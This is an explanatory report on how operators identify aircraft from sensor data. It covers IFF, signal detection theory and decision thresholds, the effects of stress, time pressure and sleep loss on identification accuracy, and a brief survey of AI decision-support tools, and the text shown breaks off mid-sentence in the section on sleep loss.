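# Reading sensor data under stress: human limits and AI decision support in military settings

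## Turning sensor returns into an identification

Armed forces often have to decide what an aircraft, a ship or a person is before anyone on their side has seen it. An operator, the person who reads the sensor display or report, first judges whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. A commander may then order a warning or a shot based on that judgement. Radar echoes, radio replies and camera images often arrive incomplete, an enemy may have falsified some of them, and the people reading them may be tired, frightened and short of time. A crew that makes a mistake can shoot down an airliner or an aircraft of its own side, or it can let an attacker through.

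Air-defence systems have automated parts of the identification process since the 1980s, and armed forces are now adding machine-learning software. Whether the software helps depends on what operators already do well or badly, and that depends on how the process works.

The US armed forces have published their air defence procedure in some detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines identification as both determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile and the resulting label. Combat identification is a stricter kind, accurate enough to support a decision to fire. A new edition replaced the 2017 text on 6 April 2023, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a one-verb change to the definition of combat identification.

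### One aircraft, from echo to decision

A warship might be in a strait under a civil air route when an unknown aircraft approaches from 80 kilometres away at 800 kilometres an hour. The crew would have six minutes before it is overhead. They work in the combat information centre, the room where displays show sensor data and the captain decides whether to engage.

The first step is detection, in which the ship's radar sends out pulses and receives their echoes. An aircraft may return no usable echo if it flies below the radar's horizon or behind a headland, or if it is too small and slow to stand out from the sea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff single out low, slow and small drones, which traditional early-warning systems have difficulty detecting and following. Weather, waves and birds also cause false detections by producing returns where there is no aircraft.

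A track is the system's running record of one object, with its position, speed, height and assigned identity. It exists only after a machine process or an operator has evaluated the sensor returns. Software joins successive echoes that fit a plausible path, and when two aircraft cross, it may swap their histories. Radars on two ships may produce two tracks for one aircraft, and a data link may carry a whole formation as a single track with an estimated number of aircraft.

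In the 2003 Iraq war, data fusion, the combining of reports from several sensors into one picture, did not resolve identification problems as it should have. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the performance of Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. It found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis air-defence ships and the AWACS radar aircraft lacked the communication links and the ability to match one another's tracks that people tended to assume they had.

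The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a cooperating aircraft answers with a code. A valid military code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, provided that the operator attaches it to the right track, which is not certain when two aircraft are close together on the same bearing. The lack of an answer is weak evidence of anything, because a friendly aircraft's set may have failed or hold the wrong code, or the crew may have switched it off to avoid giving away their position. Many small friendly drones carry no IFF. Airliners cannot answer queries in Mode 4, one of the five modes that US forces number 1 to 5, because it is encrypted and they do not carry the keys.

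Mode 4 had known faults. In November 2001 a Pentagon oversight council told the services to strengthen their procedures for it, which led to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002). The war in Iraq began a few months later, and the Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" there. Many training exercises had already shown the weakness, and the board's task force remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

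If an aircraft does not answer IFF, the operator turns to context, such as whether a flight plan puts an airliner there at that time and whether the aircraft is inside the civil corridor, at a normal height and on a steady course. In the formal version, called procedural identification, an operator assumes that an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the airspace rules, and may assume that it is hostile if it breaks them and nothing else identifies it. This can fail because an airliner may break the rules by leaving an hour late or flying around a storm, and an attacker may follow them deliberately. US planners therefore assign fighters to inspect returning strike aircraft in case an enemy has followed them home. Formation assessment, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff gloss as "guilt by association", is a riskier shortcut that extends the identity of one aircraft to others flying with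 it.

Behaviour is harder to judge than position. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, and finds that the latter lack accurate models and direct observations. The operator has to make both kinds. Speed and heading show fairly well where the aircraft will be in a minute, but a descent towards the ship may be the start of an attack or an approach to a nearby airport, and the radar data does not show which.

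Positive identification removes some of the guesswork because it relies on physical evidence about the aircraft. Besides IFF, the accepted methods include matching a radar contact to an authenticated voice report, recognizing the aircraft's type from its radar return or emissions, and sending a pilot to look. Each method requires equipment or time that the crew may not have.

The track then receives a label. The US procedure uses an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts tracks into categories such as friendly, neutral, hostile and unknown. Data links send the label to other units, sometimes without the evidence behind it. Units with different equipment may not see the same identity information, so a crew that receives "hostile" may never learn that the label rested on a missing IFF reply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise planners to limit the number of symbols to reduce confusion.

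Patriot and Aegis can also assign the identity automatically. This saves time and labour when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that it can lead to mistaken identifications, fire on friendly forces or civilians, and accidental protection of an enemy.

Identifying an aircraft as hostile does not by itself authorise a crew to fire on it. US doctrine has separate authorities to identify, to commit (send an interceptor or point a tracking radar) and to engage. A unit that holds both commit and engage authority must still treat engagement as a separate decision. A higher headquarters also sets a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A change in status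 can therefore change whether a crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft, even if the evidence about it stays the same.

If time allows, the crew of the warship will first warn the aircraft by radio. A pilot tuned to another frequency will not hear the warning, and his silence then looks like a further sign of hostility, in addition to the missing IFF reply. But a single electrical fault could explain both silences, in which case a crew that treats them as independent evidence counts the same fault twice. A Patriot battery "can be very much alone", as the Defense Science Board remarked, and a unit that has lost its communications must identify the aircraft without outside help.

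### The operator's task and the software that supports it

An operator needs situation awareness to take even one track through these steps. This means knowing what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. An operator can easily get one of these right and another wrong. They may know the position of every track on the screen but misread what one of them is doing, or identify an aircraft correctly but fail to see that it will cross the ship's path within a minute.

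Workload is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited attention, memory and time. Twenty tracks create more workload than two, and equipment that needs managing adds to it. For this reason, *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (National Research Council, 1997), which assessed a helmet-mounted display for US infantry, treated operating new technology as a burden in its own right.

Stress differs from workload, though heavy workload often causes it. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, define stress as what occurs when a person perceives that the demands of a situation exceed their ability to adapt. Because stress depends on perception, two operators may have the same twenty tracks and only one may feel overwhelmed. The National Research Council panel noted that too little demand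 is also destructive when it lasts a long time, especially when people don't know what is coming. Soldiers may wait for hours and then go from underload to massive overload in moments, and the panel found that researchers knew little about this transition.

An AI decision support system is software that uses machine learning or generative models to sort, label or summarise data or to recommend an action, while leaving the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same boundary, excluding physical control such as the final guidance of a missile or the steering of a drone swarm. The definition also excludes automatic functions that label tracks with no person in the loop.

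The systems on the market or in use do several kinds of work:

- Recognition and fusion tools combine imagery and other data to mark friendly and enemy forces; Palantir's AIP, an American product, joins separate data streams to support awareness and target identification.
- Anomaly detectors pick out ship movements or financial transactions that depart from the usual pattern.
- Language-model assistants summarise reports and answer questions about them; Scale AI markets its chatbot Donovan as one that a customer can adapt to classified data.
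- Planning tools propose courses of action or match weapons to targets; Anticipe, from the French company Thales, couples machine learning with a wargaming tool.
- Forecasting tools estimate when equipment will fail, whether an enemy is preparing for war, or how likely a plan is to succeed.

Probasco and colleagues drew their examples largely from what American vendors and officials had advertised, and they did not know exactly how each product worked. Some of the uses they list were only proposals. The list is better evidence of what armed forces want than of how well the products work.

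### Identification as a statistical decision

The operator eventually has to turn the evidence into a yes or a no. That answer depends on both how good the evidence is and how much of it the operator demands. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two factors.

The primer in *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, describes the simplest case, in which everything known about a track is reduced to one number that is higher the more hostile the track looks. The numbers for harmless tracks scatter around a low average and those for hostile tracks around a higher one, and the two distributions overlap. The observer picks a cut-off, called the decision criterion, and labels every track above it hostile. A hostile track above the cut-off is a hit and one below it is a miss. A harmless track above the cut-off is a false alarm and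 one below it is a correct rejection.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. If both scatters follow normal curves of equal width, it follows from two observable rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Moving the criterion changes both rates and leaves d' as it was. Only better evidence, or better use of it, raises d'.

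Experimenters can measure both quantities in a shooting task. Cantelon and colleagues had 79 US soldiers learn a friendly and an enemy camouflage pattern and then decide whether to shoot animated figures that walked towards them in a virtual environment. The experimenters blended the two patterns so that the correct one made up between 51% and 100% of the image. The soldiers' performance varied with the clarity of the pattern. Each soldier did the task twice, once with an electric shock for every miss or false alarm and once with only a vibration. The threat of shock affected the soldiers' decision speed and confidence, but not their sensitivity or their response bias, which is the lean towards one answer that the criterion produces. It also didn't change the emotions they reported, so the experiment is weak evidence about the stress of combat.

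Where should the criterion lie? Count all costs and values as positive numbers. Calling a hostile track hostile earns the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. Calling a harmless track hostile incurs the cost of a false alarm and forgoes the value of a correct rejection. The call pays, on average, when

P(hostile, given the evidence) × (cost of miss + value of hit) > P(harmless, given the evidence) × (cost of false alarm + value of correct rejection)

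Bayes' rule splits each of these probabilities into the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that really are hostile or harmless, and the probability of seeing such evidence from a track of that kind. Rearranging gives a rule for the evidence alone. The operator should say "hostile" when the evidence is more than beta times as probable from a hostile track as from a harmless one, where

beta = [P(harmless) / P(hostile)] × [(cost of false alarm + value of correct rejection) / (cost of miss + value of hit)]

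Beta rises when enemies are rare and falls when misses do more harm. The formula prescribes how people should set beta rather than describing how they do. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* notes that a person may set the criterion on a whim or at random, although researchers usually assume that people come near the best total outcome.

Suppose that 1,000 tracks pass the warship in a month and 10 of them are hostile. If the operator catches 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, d' is high, at about 3.29. But on average the operator would raise 49.5 false alarms and 9.5 true ones, so only about 16% of the alarms would be real.

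If a miss and a false alarm count equally, this operator is far too ready to say "hostile". Beta is 990/10, or 99, which puts the best criterion 3.04 standard deviations above the harmless average, rather than the operator's 1.64. With the same eyes and radar, the operator would catch about 60% of the hostile tracks and raise about 1.2 false alarms. Total errors would fall from 50 to about 5.

Few captains would accept that trade-off, because it lets four of the ten attackers through. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, beta drops to 1 and the best criterion is the one the operator began with. If the two errors count equally, the operator should act only on tracks that are more likely hostile than not, but at 99 to 1 the operator should act on any track with more than a one in a hundred chance of being hostile.

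The table adds a case in which jamming, say, has cut sensitivity to 2.

| Sensitivity | Weight of a miss against a false alarm | Hostile tracks caught, of 10 | Harmless tracks flagged, of 990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 99 to 1 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 3.29 | equal | 6.0 | 1.2 | 84% |
| 2.00 | 99 to 1 | 8.4 | 157 | 5% |
| 2.00 | equal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 67% |

These weights depend heavily on what an alarm leads to. A rate of 49.5 false alarms a month is a nuisance if each one prompts a second look, but it would mean mass killing if each one prompted a missile launch. A sensible procedure therefore sets a low threshold for attention and a much higher one for firing, which the American separation of commit authority from engagement authority allows.

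The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the same trade-off in words. A commander balances confidence in the identification against the risk of getting it wrong. When many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, the commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that no "leaker" reaches its target. In the formula, beta falls because the base rate of hostile tracks is higher and a miss would do more harm.

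A criterion that suits one kind of war can cause errors in another. In the 30 days of fighting that the Defense Science Board reviewed, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A 5% false-alarm rate, applied once to each sortie, would have produced about 2,050 false alarms. Patriot's actual rate was far lower, because most aircraft look nothing like a ballistic missile on radar. But up to 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur, and Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents. The system ran largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust it. The task force thought this design was right for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

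A machine that raises alerts also has a criterion, the threshold that determines when it alerts. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues note that users can often adjust this threshold, but that nobody knew whether they adjust it well. A buyer who is told that a detector catches 95% of threats also needs to know its false-alarm rate and the base rate of threats where it will operate.

The model has limits in a real strait. The operator does not know the base rate, which may change overnight. There is no agreed way to weigh a lost ship against a lost airliner. An enemy who knows what harmless tracks look like will try to imitate them, so the two scatters will shift. Any precise value of beta is therefore doubtful, but the distinction between sensitivity and criterion, which is the useful part of the model, still holds.

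A crew may fire on an airliner because its evidence was poor, or because it had fair evidence and a low threshold for firing. If the evidence was poor, the remedies are working IFF sets, tracks that agree between ships, another sensor, and practice in telling types of aircraft apart. Raising the threshold in that case would mostly trade false alarms for misses, as the lower rows of the table show. If the threshold was too low, the remedies are a stricter weapons control status, different rules of engagement, or an honest briefing on how many of the aircraft overhead are civilian. A crew with orders to fire on anything it cannot prove friendly will not hold fire because it has a better radar. An investigator can seldom tell from a single wrong shot which fault caused it, and needs the crew's hits and false alarms over many tracks, which usually only exercises and experiments supply.

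## How threat and time pressure change what an operator sees and decides

A frightened operator may lose sensitivity, or may keep it but set a lower criterion for saying "hostile". Experimenters have found both changes in people under threat, and which one occurs seems to depend on the task and what the person stands to lose. Both can begin within seconds or minutes, well before sleep loss or heat would have an effect.

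### What the body does in the first minutes

Perceiving a threat starts two chemical responses in the body. *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* (January 2026) describes one in which the sympathetic nerves and the inner part of the adrenal glands release noradrenaline and related substances, and another in which a chain of hormones leads to the release of cortisol. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (2020) describes the noradrenaline and dopamine response as fast and the cortisol response as slower. Cortisol usually peaks twenty minutes or more after the stressor begins. The aircraft approaching the warship in the strait would be overhead in six minutes, so stress would affect the crew mostly through the fast response.

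Noradrenaline and dopamine affect the prefrontal cortex, the brain region behind the forehead. Arnsten (2009), in *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function*, reports that in calm conditions this region holds information in mind after it has gone from view, keeps attention on what matters to the task, restrains unsuitable actions and detects errors. An operator relies on it to remember that a flight plan puts an airliner in the area while reading the speed of a different track.

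Neuroscientists worked out the mechanism largely in monkeys. In the standard task, a monkey sees a cue, remembers its position for several seconds, and then looks at that position. During the delay, cells that represent the position keep one another firing. Moderate noradrenaline strengthens that firing, and moderate dopamine quiets cells that represent other positions. Stress raises both chemicals too far. Noradrenaline then activates receptors that respond only to high concentrations and suppress the firing. Excess dopamine also suppresses it. Datta and Arnsten (2019), in *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, attribute this suppression to potassium channels that open and weaken the connections between cells.

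Drugs that block those receptors prevent the impairment in stressed animals, which is good evidence that the chemicals cause it.

High levels of the same chemicals strengthen the amygdala, a brain structure central to fear, and the amygdala then triggers the release of more. Attention shifts from what the task requires to whatever is bright, loud or moving. An operator watching a radar display might focus on a flashing symbol and forget the flight plan they saw a minute earlier.

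### How large the loss is

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. It compared stressed and unstressed people using Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative value means the stressed people did worse.

Stress had a small negative effect on working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind (g = −0.197 across 34 studies and 1,353 people). If scores follow normal curves, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if stress had no effect.

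The effect of stress varied with how much a task demanded of memory. In tasks that pushed memory to its limit, such as comparing each letter with the one three places back, g was −0.303. In easier tasks it was −0.049, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stress may therefore impair memory in an operator following twenty tracks but not in one following two.

More severe stressors also caused larger working-memory losses. Shields and colleagues graded the stressors on a four-point scale, with the top grade kept for ordeals such as an hour as a mock prisoner of war. The loss grew by about 0.13 with each step up the scale. It also grew with the time since the stressor began, although the reviewers had expected it to fade. The size of a group's cortisol response did not predict the loss, so cortisol alone is unlikely to explain the effects of stress.

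Cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch from one rule to another, fell by 0.300. An operator needs it to drop the label "hostile" when the track turns onto the civil airway. But the estimate comes from six studies and 280 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.577 to −0.023, so the true effect could be substantial or close to zero.

On tests of inhibition, stressed people were worse at ignoring irrelevant information (−0.208) but better at stopping an action they had been about to take (+0.296). The improvement, if real, would help a crew that is close to firing. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same main title as the review, argued that the reviewers had sorted the inhibition tasks wrongly and that their conclusion might be misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the sorting as based on earlier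 research. Even with the original sorting, the improvement rests on few studies and its interval starts at 0.018, so it would be unwise to count on it in a combat information centre.

### Fewer cues and fewer options

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses, an effect known as attentional narrowing. On his account, people lose the least useful cues first, so some arousal helps by removing distractions. As arousal rises further, they start losing cues they need. This harms identification more than a task that depends on one cue, because identification draws on the IFF reply, height, course, radio emissions and flight plans together.

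In 1971, Weltman, Smith and Egstrom told volunteers in a pressure chamber that it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never changed. The volunteers did as well as a comparison group on a task in the centre of their view, but detected fewer lights at the edge.

Stress can narrow an operator's attention to conspicuous cues anywhere in the visual field. Researchers once explained this narrowing as tunnel vision, but the National Research Council panel rejected that explanation because experimenters could shift attention to the edge of the visual field by making cues there more conspicuous. A stressed operator may therefore overlook an altitude reading in the middle of the screen because an alarm is flashing in the corner. The operator's beliefs also affect which cues seem important, so someone who already suspects an attack may disregard the airline timetable.

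Narrowing can also affect which options a person considers. In *Decision making under stress*, Keinan (1987) had 101 students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer, some of them under threat of electric shock. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the alternatives, which psychologists call premature closure, and they scanned the alternatives less systematically. The way students scanned was related to whether they answered correctly. Keinan set no time limit, so the threat alone made them hurry.

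The students who could control the threat performed no differently from those who could not. This is hard to reconcile with Arnsten's report that people who felt in control, even mistakenly, were often not impaired. The question is hard to settle because ethical rules let volunteers leave at any time, so they always have some control.

Premature closure does not always lead to a worse decision, because the first plausible answer an operator settles on may be right. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty in which stress had significant effects only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy.

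### What the arousal curve establishes

Many writers on stress rely on an inverted U, in which performance first rises with arousal and then falls. They usually credit it to Yerkes and Dodson (1908), who trained mice to choose a white box over a black one by shocking them for each mistake. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with a moderate or weak shock. When the choice was easy, they learned faster with stronger shocks across the range tested.

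Yerkes and Dodson tested how the strength of a shock affected how quickly a few mice learned. They did not measure arousal. Later psychologists relabelled the shock axis "arousal" and applied the curve to trained people doing almost any task.

The National Research Council panel called the arousal theory untestable. A researcher can explain any good result by placing the person near the peak of the curve and any bad one by placing them past it, but can't predict where a given operator will be. The panel preferred a model by Hancock and Warm (1989), whose curve has a broad, flat top. In this model, people under rising stress maintain their performance for a while by working harder and ignoring irrelevant cues, and then they fail. Errors appear before the body shows signs of breaking down, so an operator with no visible strain may already be making mistakes. The panel admitted that this model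 doesn't predict where an individual will fail either.

The evidence for an inverted U is stronger in studies of brain chemistry. Experimenters directly raised and lowered noradrenaline and dopamine signalling and found that working memory got worse at both extremes. But a supervisor can't observe those levels in an operator on watch.

Practice more reliably changes how stress affects performance. Arnsten traces the research back to the Second World War, when pilots who had been highly skilled in peacetime crashed in battle because of mental errors. The experiments that followed showed that stress harmed performance on tasks requiring complex, flexible thought but could improve it on simple or well-rehearsed ones. Stress harms performance least on overlearned tasks in which the same signal always requires the same response. Answering a radio call is such a task, but identifying a silent aircraft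 often isn't, because the same descent can require different responses on different days.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Time pressure can cause errors in someone who feels no fear at all. Psychologists commonly model a fast choice as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person says "hostile" if it reaches an upper boundary b and "harmless" if it reaches a lower boundary −b. With noise of one unit,

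P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vb))

mean decision time = (b/v) × tanh(vb)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as vb grows. A distant boundary makes the person slow and accurate, and a near one makes them fast and careless. The values below are invented to show the pattern.

| Condition | Rate v | Boundary b | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |
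| Lower boundary | 1 | 0.75 | 82% | 0.48 s |
| Slower accumulation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.91 s |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.75 | 68% | 0.54 s |

An operator who hurries can make as many errors as one who takes in evidence at half the normal rate, but an observer can distinguish them by their decision times. The hurried operator can regain 95% accuracy by taking an average of 1.36 seconds per decision, while the slowed operator would need about 5.4 seconds.

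The boundary in this model differs from the decision criterion. Lowering the boundary on both sides produces more misses and more false alarms, so d' calculated from the answers would fall, here from about 3.3 to 1.8. A shift in the criterion corresponds to a different starting point. If the total in the first row began at 0.5 instead of zero, the operator would catch 98% of hostile tracks instead of 95%, and false alarms would rise from 5% to 13%. Decisions on hostile tracks would also come sooner, after 0.95 seconds on average.

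People told to hurry in experiments usually lower the boundary. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) found in *The hare and the tortoise* that the quality of the evidence people used could fall as well. There is less direct evidence that threat slows accumulation, but attentional narrowing is a reason to expect it, because a person who samples fewer relevant cues takes in less information per second. Keinan's students, who answered early even though they had no time limit, look more like people who had lowered the boundary.

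### Interrogators in a line-up

Military survival schools put people under stress that no university laboratory could impose. Trainees evade pursuers in the wild and are then interrogated in a mock prison camp. In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) tested more than 500 of these trainees on whether they could later pick out their interrogators. Some interrogations were harsh and included physical confrontation, and others were milder.

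According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary, *Study Finds High Risk of Error in Eyewitness Identification* (2025), 30% of the trainees correctly identified the high-stress interrogator in a line-up, against 62% for the low-stress one. When photographs were shown one at a time, the figures were 49% and 76%. Trainees who were completely certain were right no more often than those who had doubts.

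High stress reduced correct identifications and increased false ones. If the trainees had only become more or less willing to name someone, both rates would have moved in the same direction, so their sensitivity, or ability to tell the right person from the wrong one, must have fallen. The line-up complicates this inference because someone who picks the wrong face can't also pick the right one, which links the two rates more closely than in a radar task.

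The experiment's design also allows other explanations. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, each trainee went through both interrogations, about 40 minutes each and four hours apart, but other press accounts describe the arrangement differently. The trainees had also been through days of hardship, so fear was not the only strain on them. They were remembering a face afterwards, whereas an operator classifies a track while looking at it. The experiment is a better guide to the reliability of witnesses after an attack than to operators' performance at the console.

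Valentine and Mesout (2008) found a similar pattern among visitors to a horror attraction in London. Of the 28 more anxious visitors, 18% later picked out the actor who had frightened them and 54% picked somebody else. Of the 28 calmer visitors, 75% picked out the actor and 21% picked somebody else. The researchers sorted visitors by how anxious they had felt, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

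Across many such experiments the effect is smaller. Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory*, found an overall effect of −0.31 for both correct identifications and accuracy of recall. The effect was larger when the culprit was in the line-up than when he was absent, which suggests that stress increases missed culprits more than accusations of innocent people. Sauerland and colleagues (2016) stressed volunteers with a laboratory procedure before a staged crime and found no effect on identification. Their stressor was unrelated to the person volunteers had to remember, whereas the interrogator was himself the threat.

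A later simulated hostage-taking also produced low rates of correct identification. Dolan (2024), in *United Nations hostage simulation reveals how biased instructions skew eyewitness identifications*, reports that the wording of the instructions skewed the witnesses' choices too. Even when people remember an event poorly, instructions can still change how readily they identify someone.

### Police officers facing return fire

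The clearest evidence of a changed criterion comes from a shooting task. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers respond to video suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. Each officer did the test twice, and in the high-anxiety version the experimenters switched on a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at the officer.

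When the cannon was on, the officers shot at surrendering suspects more often, responded faster to armed ones, and aimed less accurately. The experimenters identified a response bias towards shooting, meaning a lower criterion. The officers' gaze hardly changed, so they were apparently still looking in the right places, and the experimenters concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of threat than on what they saw. The accumulation model produces the same pattern of faster shots at armed suspects and more wrong shots at unarmed ones when the total starts closer to "shoot".

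This result could reflect fear or a calculation about consequences. The cannon raised the penalty for hesitating in front of an armed suspect but left the penalty for shooting a surrendering one unchanged. Under the formula for beta, the optimal threshold is then lower, even for someone who feels no anxiety. The soldiers tested by Cantelon and colleagues, by contrast, risked a shock for both misses and false alarms, and neither their response bias nor their sensitivity changed. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but both results would make sense if people under threat shift towards whichever error hurts them less.

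For a ship's crew, the consequences of a mistake look more like those in the police experiment. The crew may die if they fail to fire at an attacker, while mistakenly firing at an airliner harms its passengers.

The police result also bears on the claim that stress makes people better at stopping themselves. In a typical laboratory test of stopping, people withhold a response when they get an explicit signal, but the officers had to work out whether there was a reason to stop. Stress could therefore make someone better at obeying a "hold fire" order and still make them more likely to shoot the wrong person before the order arrives.

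### Experience, and the limits of mild stress

Unlike students who have never seen a problem before, experienced people often don't need to compare their options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) interviewed American fireground commanders about difficult fires and examined 156 decisions. They found signs that a commander had weighed two options against each other in fewer than 12% of the decisions. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how commanders made the rest. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, so he knows which cues to watch, what goal is reasonable and what the usual response is. He imagines carrying out that response and adopts it unless he sees it going wrong.

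Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) interviewed US Navy officers about air-defence incidents and found that the officers put most of their effort into working out what a track was, usually by matching its features to a pattern they knew. Once they had decided what it was, the action tended to follow.

On this view, an expert who stops early may be doing the job properly. Recognition uses less working memory than comparison does, so stress should impair it less. However, the evidence comes largely from interviews after the event, and people who acted quickly may not remember the alternatives they rejected. The model also describes how experts decide without guaranteeing that they decide correctly, and a confident match to the wrong pattern feels the same as a match to the right one.

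The laboratory evidence also doesn't settle what would happen in combat. Most volunteers face at most cold water, a public speech or a brief shock, and they know they can stop. Shields and colleagues found larger losses with harsher stressors, which, together with the survival-school results, suggests that the pooled averages underestimate the harm. But experimenters mostly test novices on unfamiliar tasks, and a trained crew doing familiar work may hold up better than those averages imply. Researchers cannot run an experiment that would show which of these matters more.

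How well experience protects an operator also depends on the kind of experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that intuition can be trusted only where the cues predict the outcome and the person has had the chance to learn them from feedback. Air-defence crews get plenty of practice with airliners, but most have seen hostile aircraft only in exercises, where the attackers behave as the planners expected real attackers to behave.

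## Sleep loss, exertion, heat and long watches

Fear can change a crew's decisions within minutes, but the crew may already have slept too little for a week or be four hours into an uneventful watch. These slower strains cause different errors. A frightened operator tends to use fewer cues, while a tired one may miss everything on the display for a few seconds and then carry on as normal.

### Lost sleep and lapses of attention

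Sleep researchers rely heavily on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test. In this test, which usually lasts ten minutes, a counter appears on a screen at irregular intervals, and the person presses a button each time. After a night without sleep, many responses are as quick as usual, but some take more than half a second and a few never come. Researchers call these slow or missing responses lapses.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles covering 1,533 people who had stayed awake for up to 48 hours. Its effect sizes are on the same scale as Shields and colleagues' figures for stress.

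| Function | Measure | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Lapses | −0.762 | −0.948 to −0.576 |
| Simple attention | Reaction time | −0.732 | −0.874 to −0.590 |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.555 | −0.741 to −0.368 |
| Complex attention, such as ignoring a misleading cue | Accuracy | −0.479 | −0.640 to −0.318 |
| Short-term memory | Recall | −0.383 | −0.647 to −0.118 |
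| Processing speed | Reaction time | −0.302 | −0.464 to −0.140 |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.125 | −0.268 to 0.016 |

The working-memory loss is nearly three times the −0.197 that Shields and colleagues found under acute stress, but the ratio is rough because the two reviews pooled different tests. The reasoning figure comes from only twelve comparisons, so a real loss may have gone undetected.

Surprisingly, sleep loss does the most harm to performance on the simplest test. One explanation is that all mental work depends on staying alert, and a dull test exposes any lapse. Another is that interesting tasks hold a person's attention without much effort. The table gives less support to a third theory, that sleep loss particularly impairs the prefrontal cortex, since the worst results would then be expected on tests of planning and control. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation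 on Performance across Cognitive Domains* also reports larger effects on sustained attention than on working memory, and no sign that harder memory tasks suffered more than easy ones. Acute stress, by contrast, did the most harm to the hardest memory tasks.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reasoning test presents all the facts, whereas an operator has to notice them first. Suppose the operator in the earlier example, who catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, now lapses on one track in ten and treats it as harmless. The hit rate falls to 85.5% and the false-alarm rate to 4.5%, so the d' calculated from these rates drops from 3.29 to about 2.75. Lowering the criterion can't fix this, because even an operator who called every track they noticed hostile would still miss a tenth of the hostile tracks.

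A real track usually stays on the display for minutes, so a lapse of a few seconds matters less than it does in the laboratory. Lapses matter more when the evidence is brief, such as a short radio reply.

Sleep loss also weakens the ability to hold back a response. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* found moderately worse performance on two standard tests of this ability, whereas Shields and colleagues had found that acute stress slightly improved it. A tired crew may therefore be slower to obey a late order to hold fire.

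### Reading a tactical picture while tired

Lim and Dinges left out experiments on decision-making because the outcomes varied too much to combine. The evidence on how tired people read a tactical situation comes from a few separate studies.

*The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* (Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, 1994) describes a study by Banderet and colleagues (1981), who ran five-person artillery teams from the US 82nd Airborne Division through 36 hours of simulated operations. The teams received target locations, plotted them on a map, checked that they weren't hospitals, schools or churches, and worked out the settings for the guns. Their calculations stayed accurate, but after about 24 hours they stopped updating the map and no longer knew where they were in relation to friendly and enemy units. When the experimenters asked for fire on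 a hospital, the teams queried the request early on but later fired without hesitation.

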